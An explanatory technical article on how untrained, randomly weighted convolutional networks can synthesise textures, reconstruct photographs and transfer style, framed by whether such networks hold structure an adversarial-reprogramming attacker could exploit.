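# Random neural networks as generative image models, and whether untrained networks hold structure an adversary could use

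## What an untrained network is, and why attackers come into it

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training means adjusting those weights on a dataset until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. An untrained network has the same layers and connections as a trained one, but its weights come straight from a random number generator.

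Even without training, a network can be useful for some image tasks. Since 2016, researchers have used untrained networks to make new textures, rebuild photographs and repair damaged ones. These results also interest computer security researchers, because an outsider might be able to repurpose a network that already contains usable structure.

### Layers, filters and feature maps

Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter 3 pixels wide and 3 pixels high, spanning three colours, has 27 weights. Each filter slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies every weight by the image value underneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution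 arithmetic for deep learning*). The resulting grid of sums is the filter's feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. The next layer takes these maps as input in place of the three colours, so its filters are 3 by 3 by 64.

Each number in a feature map depends only on a small patch of the image, and the layer uses the same weights at every position. A patch of brick therefore gives the same response in the left half of a picture as in the right. The layer also stays small, with 1,728 weights for 64 filters of 27 weights each, whatever the size of the image. These properties hold for any weights, including random ones.

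After the sum, the layer adds a bias, a constant that belongs to the filter, and applies a nonlinearity. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of convolutional layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Pooling layers then shrink the feature maps by replacing each small window, often 2 by 2, with its average or maximum. Each cell of a pooled map covers a wider area of the original picture, so filters deep in the network respond to large regions even though they are only 3 cells wide.

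VGG-19, an image classifier that appears throughout this literature, is a typical example. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) describes it as having 16 convolutional layers and 5 pooling layers, followed by 3 layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer. The last layer is the readout, which turns features into an answer, in this case one score for each of 1,000 object categories. The architecture is the fixed plan of layers, filter sizes and connections.

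### Gradient descent, on the weights or on the image

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight θ a small step the other way,

θ ← θ − α · ∂(loss)/∂θ,

where α sets the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times.

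Backpropagation, which computes these gradients, works backwards through the layers and can continue past the first layer to the pixels. One can therefore hold the weights fixed and use gradient descent to change the image. He, Wang and Hopcroft start with an image of pure noise, pass it through a network with random weights, and compare its features with those of a chosen photograph. They then change the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeat. An attacker who knows the weights of somebody else's network but cannot alter them can use the same procedure on its inputs.

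### Random weights and why their scale matters

To initialise a network, software usually draws each weight independently from a distribution centred on zero. The weights have to differ because identical filters would receive identical gradients and stay identical. The user chooses the standard deviation of the draws, s, and a poor choice can make a deep network hard to train.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out why. Consider a unit with n inputs; for a 3-by-3 filter over 64 feature maps, n is 576. The unit computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Because the weights are independent and average zero, the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean square of y is n·s² times the mean square of the inputs. Those inputs have themselves come through a ReLU. Before the ReLU their values lay symmetrically around zero, so setting the negative ones to zero removed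 half of the mean square. From one layer to the next, then, the mean square of the signal is multiplied by

n·s²/2,

and over L layers of the same width by (n·s²/2) to the power L. The factor equals 1 when s = √(2/n), which is the rule now known as He initialisation.

The rule gives s = 0.059 for n = 576, and s = 0.021 for a layer fed by 512 feature maps, where n is 4,608. If s is 0.01 in that layer instead, the layer multiplies the mean square by 0.23, and ten such layers leave less than a millionth of the original. If s is 0.04, ten such layers multiply the mean square by more than 400,000.

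Gradients passing back through the network follow nearly the same formula. He and colleagues calculated that in a ten-layer member of the VGG family with s = 0.01, gradients would shrink about 17,000-fold between the tenth convolutional layer and the second, which may explain why such networks had stalled in training. They also compared their rule with an older one, s = √(1/n), which ignores the ReLU. Both rules worked in a 22-layer network, but only theirs worked in a 30-layer one. Their derivation assumed that the inputs to a unit are independent. Nguyen (2021), in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*, later replaced this heuristic argument with a proof.

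In a plain ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies all the final scores by that constant, so the ranking of the categories does not change. But if the weights have the wrong scale, the scores may be so close together or so far apart that gradient descent makes no progress.

Standard software doesn't always follow the rule either. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compares networks with brain scans, and its main result proved sensitive to the choice of analysis. It also reports that the default weights in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, are about 2.4 times smaller than He initialisation would make them. By the formula above, the mean square then falls to roughly a sixth of its value at every layer. A description of an experiment with "random weights" is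 therefore incomplete without their scale.

Batch normalisation makes the choice of s much less important. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) inserts a step just before the nonlinearity. For each feature map, this step subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both taken over every position in every image of the current batch. It then multiplies by one constant and adds another, both of which are trained along with the weights. Doubling all the weights of the preceding layer therefore leaves the output unchanged. After training, the layer uses a recorded mean and variance instead, so its output for one image no longer depends on the others in the batch. The step is then a fixed multiplication and addition, which corrects the scale only if the recorded values suit the network, and in an untrained network they may not.

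Even with the right s, a deep random ReLU network can lose the differences between its inputs. The mean square of a signal combines a part that all images share with a part that differs between them. Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, showed that the total can hold steady while the part that differs shrinks from layer to layer. A deep enough network gives almost the same output for every image, which no classifier can use. They found that batch normalisation removes this decay.

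### Architecture, weights and optimiser

When an untrained network does something useful, the cause may be its architecture, its particular random weights, or an optimiser run afterwards. The distinction matters for an attacker, who may control none of these.

One way to isolate the effect of an architecture is to draw many sets of random weights for it and see what the resulting functions have in common. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) did this for small networks without convolutions. It evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of its function, for example by the amount of high-frequency variation. With ReLUs, virtually every draw gave a simple function at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh or sine nonlinearities, the functions became far more complex as depth or weight scale increased. Some regularity therefore comes from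 the network's components before any training. But a simple function isn't necessarily useful, since a function that gives the same output for every image is as simple as a function can be.

In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) compared pairs of networks by finding each input's ten nearest neighbours according to each network's features and counting how many neighbours the two lists shared. Across 21 pairings of image-network families, the overlap between the untrained versions predicted the overlap between the trained ones, with a correlation of 0.69. This suggests that architecture influences which inputs count as similar. The particular random weights can matter too. For each layer, He, Wang and Hopcroft drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a reference image. This made their results more consistent, but it is also a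 mild form of fitting, so the resulting network is no longer quite random.

In the usual account, given in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimiser selects one of them. In practice the two roles are hard to separate. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, credited the structure of their image-producing network for its success at repairing pictures. Yet they also reported that the network could fit almost any image, including noise, and that its structure acted through the path gradient descent took. The effect therefore depends on the network and the optimiser together, and it would be a mistake to assume that it persists when someone optimises something else.

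The starting weights can also affect how well a trained network handles new images. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer network on small photographs, varying the scale of its starting weights. With plain gradient descent at a low step size, accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every version had fitted its training data almost perfectly. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was about 4 percentage points. It vanished with a well-tuned combination of gradient descent at a larger step size, momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero) and randomly altered training images.

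Failures also need careful interpretation, because their cause may lie outside the random features. An early attempt to make textures with a random VGG network produced only noise, which looked like evidence that training was essential. In *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016), Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues suspected that the optimiser had stopped too early, while He, Wang and Hopcroft blamed badly scaled weighting factors in the loss.

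### Four meanings of "generative model"

Researchers have called a random network a generative image model, or used it as one, in four senses:

- Its features supply statistics for a new image to match, as in the textures of Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues.
- Its features can be inverted to recover the image that produced them, as He, Wang and Hopcroft did.
- An optimiser fits its weights to one image, often a damaged one, as in the work of Ulyanov and colleagues.
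- It turns random noise into images directly, with no fitting at all, as in Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*.

Only direct sampling fits Baradad and colleagues' definition, in which one draws parameters θ and noise z and takes the image x = g(z; θ). Textures, inversion and fitting all need a supplied picture first, and much of the result then comes from an optimiser.

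### The argument from 2018

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced an attack that makes a fixed network perform a task the attacker chooses. The attacker changes only the network's inputs and how its output labels are interpreted. They cited the work on random textures and inverted features as support for the "potential richness" of untrained networks, and so as a reason one might expect the attack to work on them too. Does a random network's ability to produce images imply that it holds structure an attacker could use?

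## Making textures with random filters

A texture is an image of a material, such as gravel, bark or brickwork, that looks much the same wherever one crops it. Texture synthesis starts from one reference image and makes new images that look like the same material. In a gravel texture, the new pebbles should have the right sizes, colours and spacing, but different positions from those in the reference. The method therefore needs a description of the reference that keeps local patterns and discards their positions.

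### The Gram matrix and the descent from noise

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, took this description from the feature maps of a trained VGG-19. Suppose that a layer has N feature maps with M positions each, and that Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k. The layer's Gram matrix is an N-by-N table. Its entry for filters i and j is the inner product of their feature maps:

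Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ.

If two feature maps with four positions each both contain the values 2, 0, 2, 0, their inner product is 8. If the second contains 0, 2, 0, 2 instead, the inner product is 0, although only the order of its values has changed. A large entry in the matrix means that two features tend to respond strongly in the same places. Shuffling the positions of both maps in the same way leaves their inner product unchanged, so the matrix does not record where those places are. The matrix's size depends only on the number of filters, N. Since Gᵢⱼ equals Gⱼᵢ, it has N(N+1)/2 distinct entries, or 2,080 for a layer with 64 feature maps and 131,328 for one with 512.

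The loss compares the Gram matrix G of the reference with the matrix Ĝ of the new image. For layer l it is

Eₗ = 1/(4N²M²) · Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Ĝᵢⱼ)²,

and the total loss is the sum of wₗEₗ over the chosen layers. The factor wₗ is a layer weight, which the experimenter sets and which has nothing to do with the weights inside the network.

Synthesis starts from an image of random noise. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent changes the pixels until the image's Gram matrices are close to those of the reference. Gatys and colleagues used L-BFGS, a variant of gradient descent that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. A different starting image produces a different texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses the same procedure with slightly different layer weights.

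How good the textures look depends on which layers enter the loss. VGG-19 has five blocks of convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer. When Gatys and colleagues matched only conv1_1, the first convolutional layer of the first block, they got little more than noise with the right mixture of spatial frequencies. When they matched all layers up to pool4, the pooling layer after the fourth block, the results were almost indistinguishable from the reference.

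### The failure with random weights

Gatys and colleagues then tried an older, shallower image classifier. It produced poorer textures with a visible grid across them, which suggested that architecture matters. They also tried the VGG architecture with random weights, which produced no recognisable texture, and concluded that learned filters are crucial for texture generation.

This was a brief test at the end of a paper about something else. Gatys and colleagues rescaled the trained network's weights so that every filter had an average response of 1, but they did not give a scale for the random weights or say whether they rescaled them in the same way. One reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called the negative result "too simplistic to provide insights".

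### A single layer of random filters

A year later, two of the same researchers, Gatys and Bethge, helped overturn that conclusion. With Ustyuzhaninov and Brendel, they replaced the 19-layer network with a single convolutional layer followed by a ReLU, with no pooling or biases. Most versions used 11×11-pixel filters across three colour channels. The versions differed in how many filters they had and where the filters came from.

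| Filters | Origin of their weights | Feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | Waves of fixed frequency and direction | 363 or 3,267 |
| k-means | Averages of clusters of similar patches, mostly from 10 million photograph patches | 363 or 3,267 |
| PCA | Directions in which those photograph patches vary most | 363 |
| Random | Draws from a uniform distribution centred on zero | 363 or 3,267 |
| Multi-scale random | The same kind of draws, at widths of 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 23, 37 and 55 pixels | 1,024 (128 per width) |

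The k-means and PCA filters carry information about natural images, unlike the Fourier and random filters. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found that random filters did as well as the filters fitted to photographs, or better, which suggests that training on photographs isn't essential. Raising the number of feature maps from 363 to 3,267 generally improved the textures. The multi-scale random model beat all the single-scale models on every texture shown, with fewer than a third as many feature maps as the larger single-scale models.

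Linear algebra helps explain why the origin of the filters mattered so little. A patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours contains 363 numbers, so 363 linearly independent filters capture it completely, and a random set of that size is almost certain to be independent. Without the ReLU, the Gram matrix of any such set would contain the same information about how pixel values within a patch vary together. Waves, PCA directions and random filters would then impose the same constraints on the new image, though weighted differently, and extra filters would add no new constraints. Using 3,267 feature maps therefore probably helps because of the ReLU, which makes each additional filter a new measurement.

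The textures also contained structures much larger than 11 pixels, such as whole pebbles. Neighbouring filter positions share most of their pixels, so a constraint on one patch also limits the patches around it. In the multi-scale model, whose largest filters are 55 pixels wide, correct structure often extended over the whole image, as in a brick wall.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also tested whether random filters could tell textures apart. They cut ten patches of 300 by 300 pixels from each of ten textures and measured the distance between the Gram matrices of every pair. A good description should place patches of the same texture close together and patches of different textures far apart. Trained VGG features did this, but raw pixel values did not. Both random models they tested, one with 1,024 filters of 11 by 11 pixels and the other multi-scale, separated the textures about as well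 as VGG. This is more direct evidence of useful structure than a convincing picture, because it involves no optimiser. However, the ten textures were visibly different, and Gatys and colleagues had already tested their trained network on a harder task, in which a linear classifier identified the object in a photograph from the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. The correct name was among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, against 88.6% for the full network. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues did not try this with random filters.

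Researchers usually judge textures by eye. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues added a numerical measure by passing each synthetic texture through the trained VGG-19 and averaging its relative Gram-matrix error over five layers. For most of the 20 textures, this score agreed with their visual impression. The multi-scale random model scored better than the VGG model on some grid patterns, even though the VGG model generates its textures by minimising this same error. The VGG optimisation must therefore have missed a better solution. Part of the random model's success on regular patterns thus comes from an easier optimisation problem, and is little evidence of the quality of its features.

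Its textures also varied less from one noise image to the next. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues acknowledged that their method favoured similarity to the reference over variety. In deeper random networks, the optimiser sometimes reproduced the reference exactly, which defeats the purpose of texture synthesis.

An interim abstract from September 2016, *Texture synthesis using random shallow neural networks*, listed possible explanations for the success of trained networks, including the number of layers, the pooling method and the training data. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues published the final version, *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?*, in 2017, and report in its abstract that none of depth, pooling or training is essential. The group had acknowledged in the abstract of its first paper, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, that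 the samples were less variable, but the 2017 abstract omits this.

### A random VGG-19 with automatic layer weights

He, Wang and Hopcroft used VGG-19, the architecture that had failed earlier, rather than a single wide layer. They gave it average pooling and Gaussian random weights with a standard deviation of about 0.015. They kept the loss of Gatys and colleagues but set each layer's weight in the loss automatically. For each layer, they calculated the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels when the new image produces no response in that layer, which is roughly the largest gradient to expect. They averaged this gradient over all pixels and colours and weighted the layer by one divided by the absolute value of the average, so every layer had a similar influence on the image.

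With only conv1_1 in the loss, the textures showed fine grain but no larger structure. Adding conv2_1 and conv3_1 brought them close to the reference, and adding conv4_1 improved them slightly. He, Wang and Hopcroft judged the results almost indistinguishable both from the originals and from textures made with the trained network. The trained network did slightly better on neatly arranged subjects, such as a picture of cargo. The researchers also used the random network to reconstruct photographs and to repaint a photograph in the style of an artwork.

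The evidence was a handful of pictures. One NIPS (2016) reviewer asked whether different noise images would produce varied textures, which the paper does not show. Another disputed that the network was still random after it had been chosen from several random draws. However, He, Wang and Hopcroft made that choice using a single photograph of a monkey and reported similar results with other photographs, so it probably did not tailor the network to particular textures.

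### Scale as the explanation of the 2015 failure

Both groups attributed the earlier failure to scale, but they had different mechanisms in mind. An optimiser such as L-BFGS stops when its progress or the gradient falls below a fixed threshold. A gradient spread over many thousands of pixels can be tiny at each one, so the optimiser may stop while the image is still noise. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues multiplied their loss and its gradient by 10⁷ to prevent this, which does not change which image has the lowest loss. The multiplication also does not compensate for badly scaled filters, because their loss already divided the squared error by the squared size of the reference's Gram matrix, which cancelled out the scale of the filter weights.

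He, Wang and Hopcroft blamed an imbalance between layers. If the signal shrinks as it passes through the network, the deep layers contribute almost nothing to the total loss, and no single multiplier can correct that.

The imbalance can be severe with their own weights. Each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by n·s²/2, the factor that He initialisation sets to 1. With s = 0.015, and ignoring pooling, the factors between conv1_1 and conv5_1 are as follows.

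| Layers | Inputs per unit, n | Factor per layer | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 and conv2_1 | 576 | 0.065 | 0.0042 |
| conv2_2 and conv3_1 | 1,152 | 0.130 | 0.017 |
| conv3_2 to conv4_1 (four layers) | 2,304 | 0.259 | 0.0045 |
| conv4_2 to conv5_1 (four layers) | 4,608 | 0.518 | 0.072 |

The product is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. A Gram matrix contains products of two responses, so its entries, divided by the number of positions, shrink by the same factor. The loss squares those entries, so the loss at conv5_1 is roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the loss at conv1_1. Even at conv4_1 the ratio is only about 10⁻¹³. With equal layer weights, the optimiser would in effect match conv1_1 alone, and matching that layer alone had produced little more than noise even in the trained network.

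This calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct the 2015 run, whose weight scale is unknown. The NIPS reviewer who asked for more evidence on scaling also pointed out that rescaling a random network, as Gatys and colleagues had rescaled their trained one, would make the initial standard deviation irrelevant. If they did rescale the random network, the imbalance would largely disappear, and early stopping would be the likelier cause. The reviewer suggested making the scaling gradually worse to see how the textures deteriorate. Neither group reported such a test, so their explanations are plausible but unproven. Their experiments do establish that trained filters are not necessary. Later attempts to reprogram random networks failed in a similar way and were fixed similarly.

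### In what sense this is a generative model

Brochard, Zhang and Mallat (2022), in *Generalized Rectifier Wavelet Covariance Models For Texture Synthesis*, give a definition that covers all of these methods. Let x̄ be the reference image and C(x) the list of statistics measured on an image x, here the entries of its Gram matrices. The model is the set of images

{x : ‖C(x) − C(x̄)‖ ≤ ε},

where ε is a small tolerance. Physicists call such a set microcanonical. Generating a texture means finding a member of the set, and starting from random noise is a way to find different ones.

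Everything specific to gravel or brick comes from the reference image. The network is used to compute the measurements C, and the optimiser searches for an image whose measurements match those of the reference. Without a reference, the random filters define no target. The target is certain to be achievable, because the reference itself meets it exactly. The measurements don't need to mean anything to a person, as long as images with similar measurements look alike. Reprogramming a network is harder for an attacker, because the outside task determines which label the network should output for each input, and no existing image guarantees that the network can produce the required pattern of labels.

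The definition also helps explain why the textures vary so little. The multi-scale random model has 1,024 feature maps and therefore 524,800 distinct statistics, while a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains only 196,608 numbers. With so many constraints, the reference may be the only image that satisfies them all exactly, apart from shifted copies. In that case, the method can produce new textures only because it tolerates a small error. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues similarly noted that, for images of finite size, the statistics alone do not define the model, which also requires a distance and a rule for which images count as equivalent. They added that stopping the optimiser earlier gives more variety but less similarity to the reference.

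The trained model has the same problem in principle, since it uses about 852,000 statistics when it includes every layer up to pool4. In 2015, a NIPS reviewer worried that it might be copying pixels. Gatys and colleagues replied that five layers, with about 177,000 statistics, worked equally well, and that matching just 1,024 feature-map averages gave interesting textures.

Brochard and colleagues examined copying more closely by replacing the random filters with wavelets, which are wave-like filters of set sizes and directions, and varying the number of statistics. The largest version repeated recognisable patches of the reference. A version with a quarter as many statistics did so less and still captured most of the geometry. On greyscale textures, this smaller model matched the visual quality of both the random-filter model and trained VGG, using about a fifteenth as many statistics as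 the random-filter model. Much of what the random filters measure must therefore be redundant. For images that are not uniform textures, all three models sometimes copied patches, and the number of statistics did not always predict which model would do so.

### Later tests of random weights

The success of random weights depends strongly on architecture. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) studied style transfer, which matches the Gram matrices of a painting while keeping the layout of a photograph. They drew convolutional weights by He initialisation, gave all five style layers the same layer weight and did not select among draws. A random VGG-19 performed comparably to a trained one. This supports the scaling explanation, because He initialisation keeps the signal from shrinking, which removes the need for corrective layer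 weights. The support is indirect because their optimisation usually started from the photograph rather than noise.

A random ResNet-50 failed in the same experiment. ResNets have residual connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output and generally help with classification. Wang and colleagues removed these connections, and the random network's results came much closer to those of the random VGG. When they added residual connections to a network resembling VGG, its results got much worse.

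The likely reason is again a difference in scale, this time between feature maps. In a ResNet the input to each addition has passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative, and a large response tends to persist or grow from block to block. In deep layers a few feature maps dominate the Gram matrix, so the squared loss depends mostly on how well those few are matched. Wang and colleagues passed the responses through a softmax, which here flattens extreme values, before computing the loss. In a user study with 30 participants per comparison, people preferred the random ResNet with softmax to the same network without it in 84.3% of choices, and to the ordinary random VGG in 76.7%. Wang and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than learned weights for this task. But their results table compares random networks only with random ones and trained networks only with trained ones, so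 the claim that random weights match trained ones rests on visual inspection.

Their fix changed only the loss, not the network. They had also tried moving the residual connections, but one of these changes cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from 76% to 62%. An architecture that suits texture statistics may therefore be a worse classifier, and vice versa.

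Random weights have also failed outside ResNets. *Macrocanonical Models for Texture Synthesis* (2019) reports unsatisfying textures from a network without pretraining, which agrees with the 2015 result. A macrocanonical model requires the statistics to match only on average over many generated images, whereas Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues matched them in each image. The 2019 paper also used only about 2,000 statistics. Either difference could explain the failure, so random features may need many statistics or strict matching to work well.

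Random weights seem to have worked at least as well as trained ones for sound. *Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio* (2019) found that trained weights were not essential for transferring the character of one sound to another, and that random weights worked with a wider range of settings. The choice of settings affected the result more than training did, which is consistent with the earlier image experiments.

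*GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, converted the published code of the multi-scale random model to PyTorch and tested it against trained VGG on 11 textures, using nine measures of similarity to the reference. The random model scored better on seven measures, equal on one and worse on one. Most of the gaps were small, and one texture, a polka-dot pattern, influenced several of them. Without it, the random model led on four measures, tied on three and trailed on two. Ten years after the first positive results, random filters are still competitive with trained ones at this task. The scores do not settle the question of copying, because some of the measures, such as the structural similarity index, compare images position by position and so give higher scores to a method that reproduces parts of the reference in place.

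DuTell and colleagues also tested whether the statistics that best distinguish textures are the best for making them. Their model computes 28,929 statistics from hand-designed filters. They trained a single linear layer on these statistics to group crops from the same image, and ranked the statistics by their importance to that layer. Then they synthesised textures from the top-ranked statistics and from random selections of equal size. The random selections gave better textures, and 1,000 statistics were sometimes enough. DuTell and colleagues suggest that synthesis needs broad coverage of an image's appearance, while recognition relies on the few properties that separate categories. If so, good textures from random filters are weak evidence that the same filters would help an attacker whose task is classification.

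## What random features keep of an image

Random filters work for textures because a Gram matrix with enough entries determines much of the reference image, whichever filters produced it. Kun He, Yan Wang and John Hopcroft also recovered whole photographs from the features of a random network. Both results depend on how much of a supplied image a layer of random filters preserves.

### The Gram matrix without a ReLU

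A row of n numbers can be written as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more cycles over its length. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. The magnitudes together are the spectrum. An image can also be written as a sum of waves, which run across it in different directions.

*On Random Weights for Texture Generation in One Layer CNNs* (Mongia, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses this description to explain the success of random filters. The paper modifies the single-layer model of Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues by removing the ReLU and making the convolution circular, so that a filter running off one edge of the image comes back in at the opposite edge.

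A circular convolution treats each wave separately. It can change a wave's strength and phase, but it never turns one frequency into another. Waves of different frequencies have an inner product of zero, so only matching frequencies contribute to the inner product of two feature maps:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ |λₖ|² Dᵢⱼ(k).

Here |λₖ| is the magnitude of wave k in the image, and Dᵢⱼ(k) depends only on filters i and j. The wave's phase cancels in the product because both feature maps contain the same wave.

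Each entry of the Gram matrix therefore gives a linear equation in the squared magnitudes, and N filters give about N²/2 equations. Once enough of these equations are independent, only the spectrum of the reference satisfies them all. Every image with that spectrum is then a perfect match, whatever its phases, so random and trained filters define the same set of images. With too few filters, the two sets differ.

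The equations can determine the whole spectrum only if the filters are wide enough. Filters 11 pixels wide never combine pixels more than 10 apart, so they determine only a smoothed version of the spectrum.

Keeping the spectrum and randomising the phases was already a known way to make some kinds of texture. Mongia and colleagues tried it on a greyscale image and got an image of similar material with the ridges in new places. Faint horizontal and vertical lines also appeared, because the method treats opposite edges as joined.

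### What the ReLU adds

Two signals of four numbers each show why the ReLU matters. The filter subtracts each number from the next one, treating the first number as the one after the last.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.41, 3, 0.59, 3 |
| Squared magnitudes of the waves | 25, 2, 1, 2 | 25, 2, 1, 2 |
| Circular differences | 1, 1, 1, −3 | −0.41, −2.41, 2.41, 0.41 |
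| Sum of their squares | 12 | 12 |
| Differences after the ReLU | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 2.41, 0.41 |
| Sum of their squares | 3 | 6 |

The two signals have the same magnitude at every frequency and differ only in phase. The difference filter multiplies the four squared magnitudes by 0, 2, 4 and 2, and the products sum to 0 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 for both signals. Without a ReLU, the output of any filter has the same summed square for both.

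The ReLU keeps only the rises. Signal A rises in three small steps and falls in one large one, while signal B has rises and falls of equal sizes. In signal A, rises contribute 3 of the total of 12 and falls contribute 9. In signal B, each contributes 6. The split depends on phase, so a Gram matrix computed after a ReLU contains information about phase.

Mongia and colleagues proved that, for one-dimensional signals, the probability that only the original signal and its circular shifts have the same Gram matrix approaches one as the number of random filters grows. The shifts always match because the matrix ignores position. The result holds for almost all signals, namely those whose shifted copies are linearly independent.

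The proof relies on filters that happen to give a positive response at exactly one position of the signal. The ReLU sets their other responses to zero. Two such filters have a non-zero inner product only if they respond at the same position, so the Gram matrix shows which filters share a position. Its diagonal entries give the size of each response. A group of n independent filters that share a position then gives n linear equations in the n unknown signal values, and these have only one solution.

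Such filters are very rare. In a signal of 20 values whose shifted copies are uncorrelated, only about one Gaussian random filter in 52,000 responds positively at exactly one position, and the proportion roughly halves with each additional value. The proof would therefore need an impossibly large number of filters for a photograph. But it gives only a sufficient condition, so far fewer filters may be enough in practice.

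The theorem suggests that the ReLU is one reason Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues' textures varied little, since without it infinitely many images would match the reference perfectly. Deeper networks apply the ReLU repeatedly, which may constrain the images further and explain why exact copies sometimes appeared. But Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues described those copies as anecdotal and did not show them, and nobody has extended the theorem to deep networks or to two-dimensional images with ordinary edges.

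### Recovering photographs from a random VGG-19

Feature inversion recovers an image from the responses it produced in one layer. The loss compares the feature maps position by position, so it keeps the layout that a Gram matrix discards:

loss = ω/(2NM) · Σᵢₖ (Fᵢₖ − F⁰ᵢₖ)².

F⁰ᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k for the original photograph, Fᵢₖ is the response for the new image, and ω is a constant. He and colleagues reduced this loss by the same descent from noise that they used for textures. They did not add a term that favours smooth or natural-looking images, though earlier work on inverting trained networks had needed one.

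In a random VGG-19, they recovered a photograph of a monkey from each of the 16 convolutional layers and 5 pooling layers, and called the results "photographically accurate". Even the first two fully connected layers gave rough contours. The trained VGG-19 did worse, especially in its upper layers, and its fifth pooling layer rarely gave even the contours of a photograph.

The random network was also faster to invert. He and colleagues tracked the optimisation for two photographs at conv5_1, the first convolutional layer of the last block. The random network gave better reconstructions within 100 iterations than the trained one did after 2,000. Raising the limit to 4,000 iterations did not improve the trained network's results.

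These reconstructions came from the network whose weights He and colleagues had selected, layer by layer, from several random draws. Wang and colleagues objected that this selection uses the target image. Their objection applies fully only to the image of the monkey, since the same network also reconstructed images of a house, a flamingo and a girl.

Picking the best of 100 sets of weights at each of 16 layers could have added only about 106 bits of information, which is very little compared with the roughly 20 million weights in VGG-19's convolutional layers. He and colleagues also tested random weights without selection on the photograph of the girl. These too gave smaller and less variable reconstruction errors than the trained network. Selection reduced the error and the variation further, but inversion does not depend on it.

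The upper layers cannot keep all the information in an arbitrary image. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the fifth pooling layer holds 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 numbers, one-sixth of the image's 196,608. Many different images must therefore produce exactly the same features at that layer, and the quality of a reconstruction from it depends partly on which of these images the optimiser reaches.

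### Style transfer

Style transfer combines both kinds of matching. He and colleagues matched the feature maps of a photograph at conv2_2, which preserves its layout, and the Gram matrices of a painting at five layers from conv1_1 to conv5_1, which preserves its texture. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the result smooth. They used the random network to repaint a photograph of a university in the style of five well-known artworks, and mountain photographs in the style of Chinese paintings. They judged the university pictures comparable to those from a trained network, though the trained network produced slightly smoother lines and textures.

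*How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?* (Du, 2020) likewise found that style transfer worked almost as well without trained weights or biases. It even worked after Du removed the network's depth, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the loss and the optimiser.

Style transfer is weaker evidence than inversion about what features retain. Wang and colleagues pointed out that style transfer usually starts optimising from the photograph, which can make the layout term negligible. The layout may then survive because the optimiser never removed it, whereas an inversion that starts from noise has to recover the layout from the features.

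### When a random layer can be undone

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, but they can be recovered if the layer also contains the opposite filter, with every weight negated. In the earlier example, the difference filter's output for signal A after the ReLU is 1, 1, 1, 0, and the opposite filter's output is 0, 0, 0, 3. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1, 1, 1, −3, the values before the ReLU. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* that a layer made of such pairs allows perfect reconstruction if the original filters form an orthonormal basis, meaning that they are perpendicular to each other, have length 1 and span all possible inputs. Such a layer needs two outputs for every input value.

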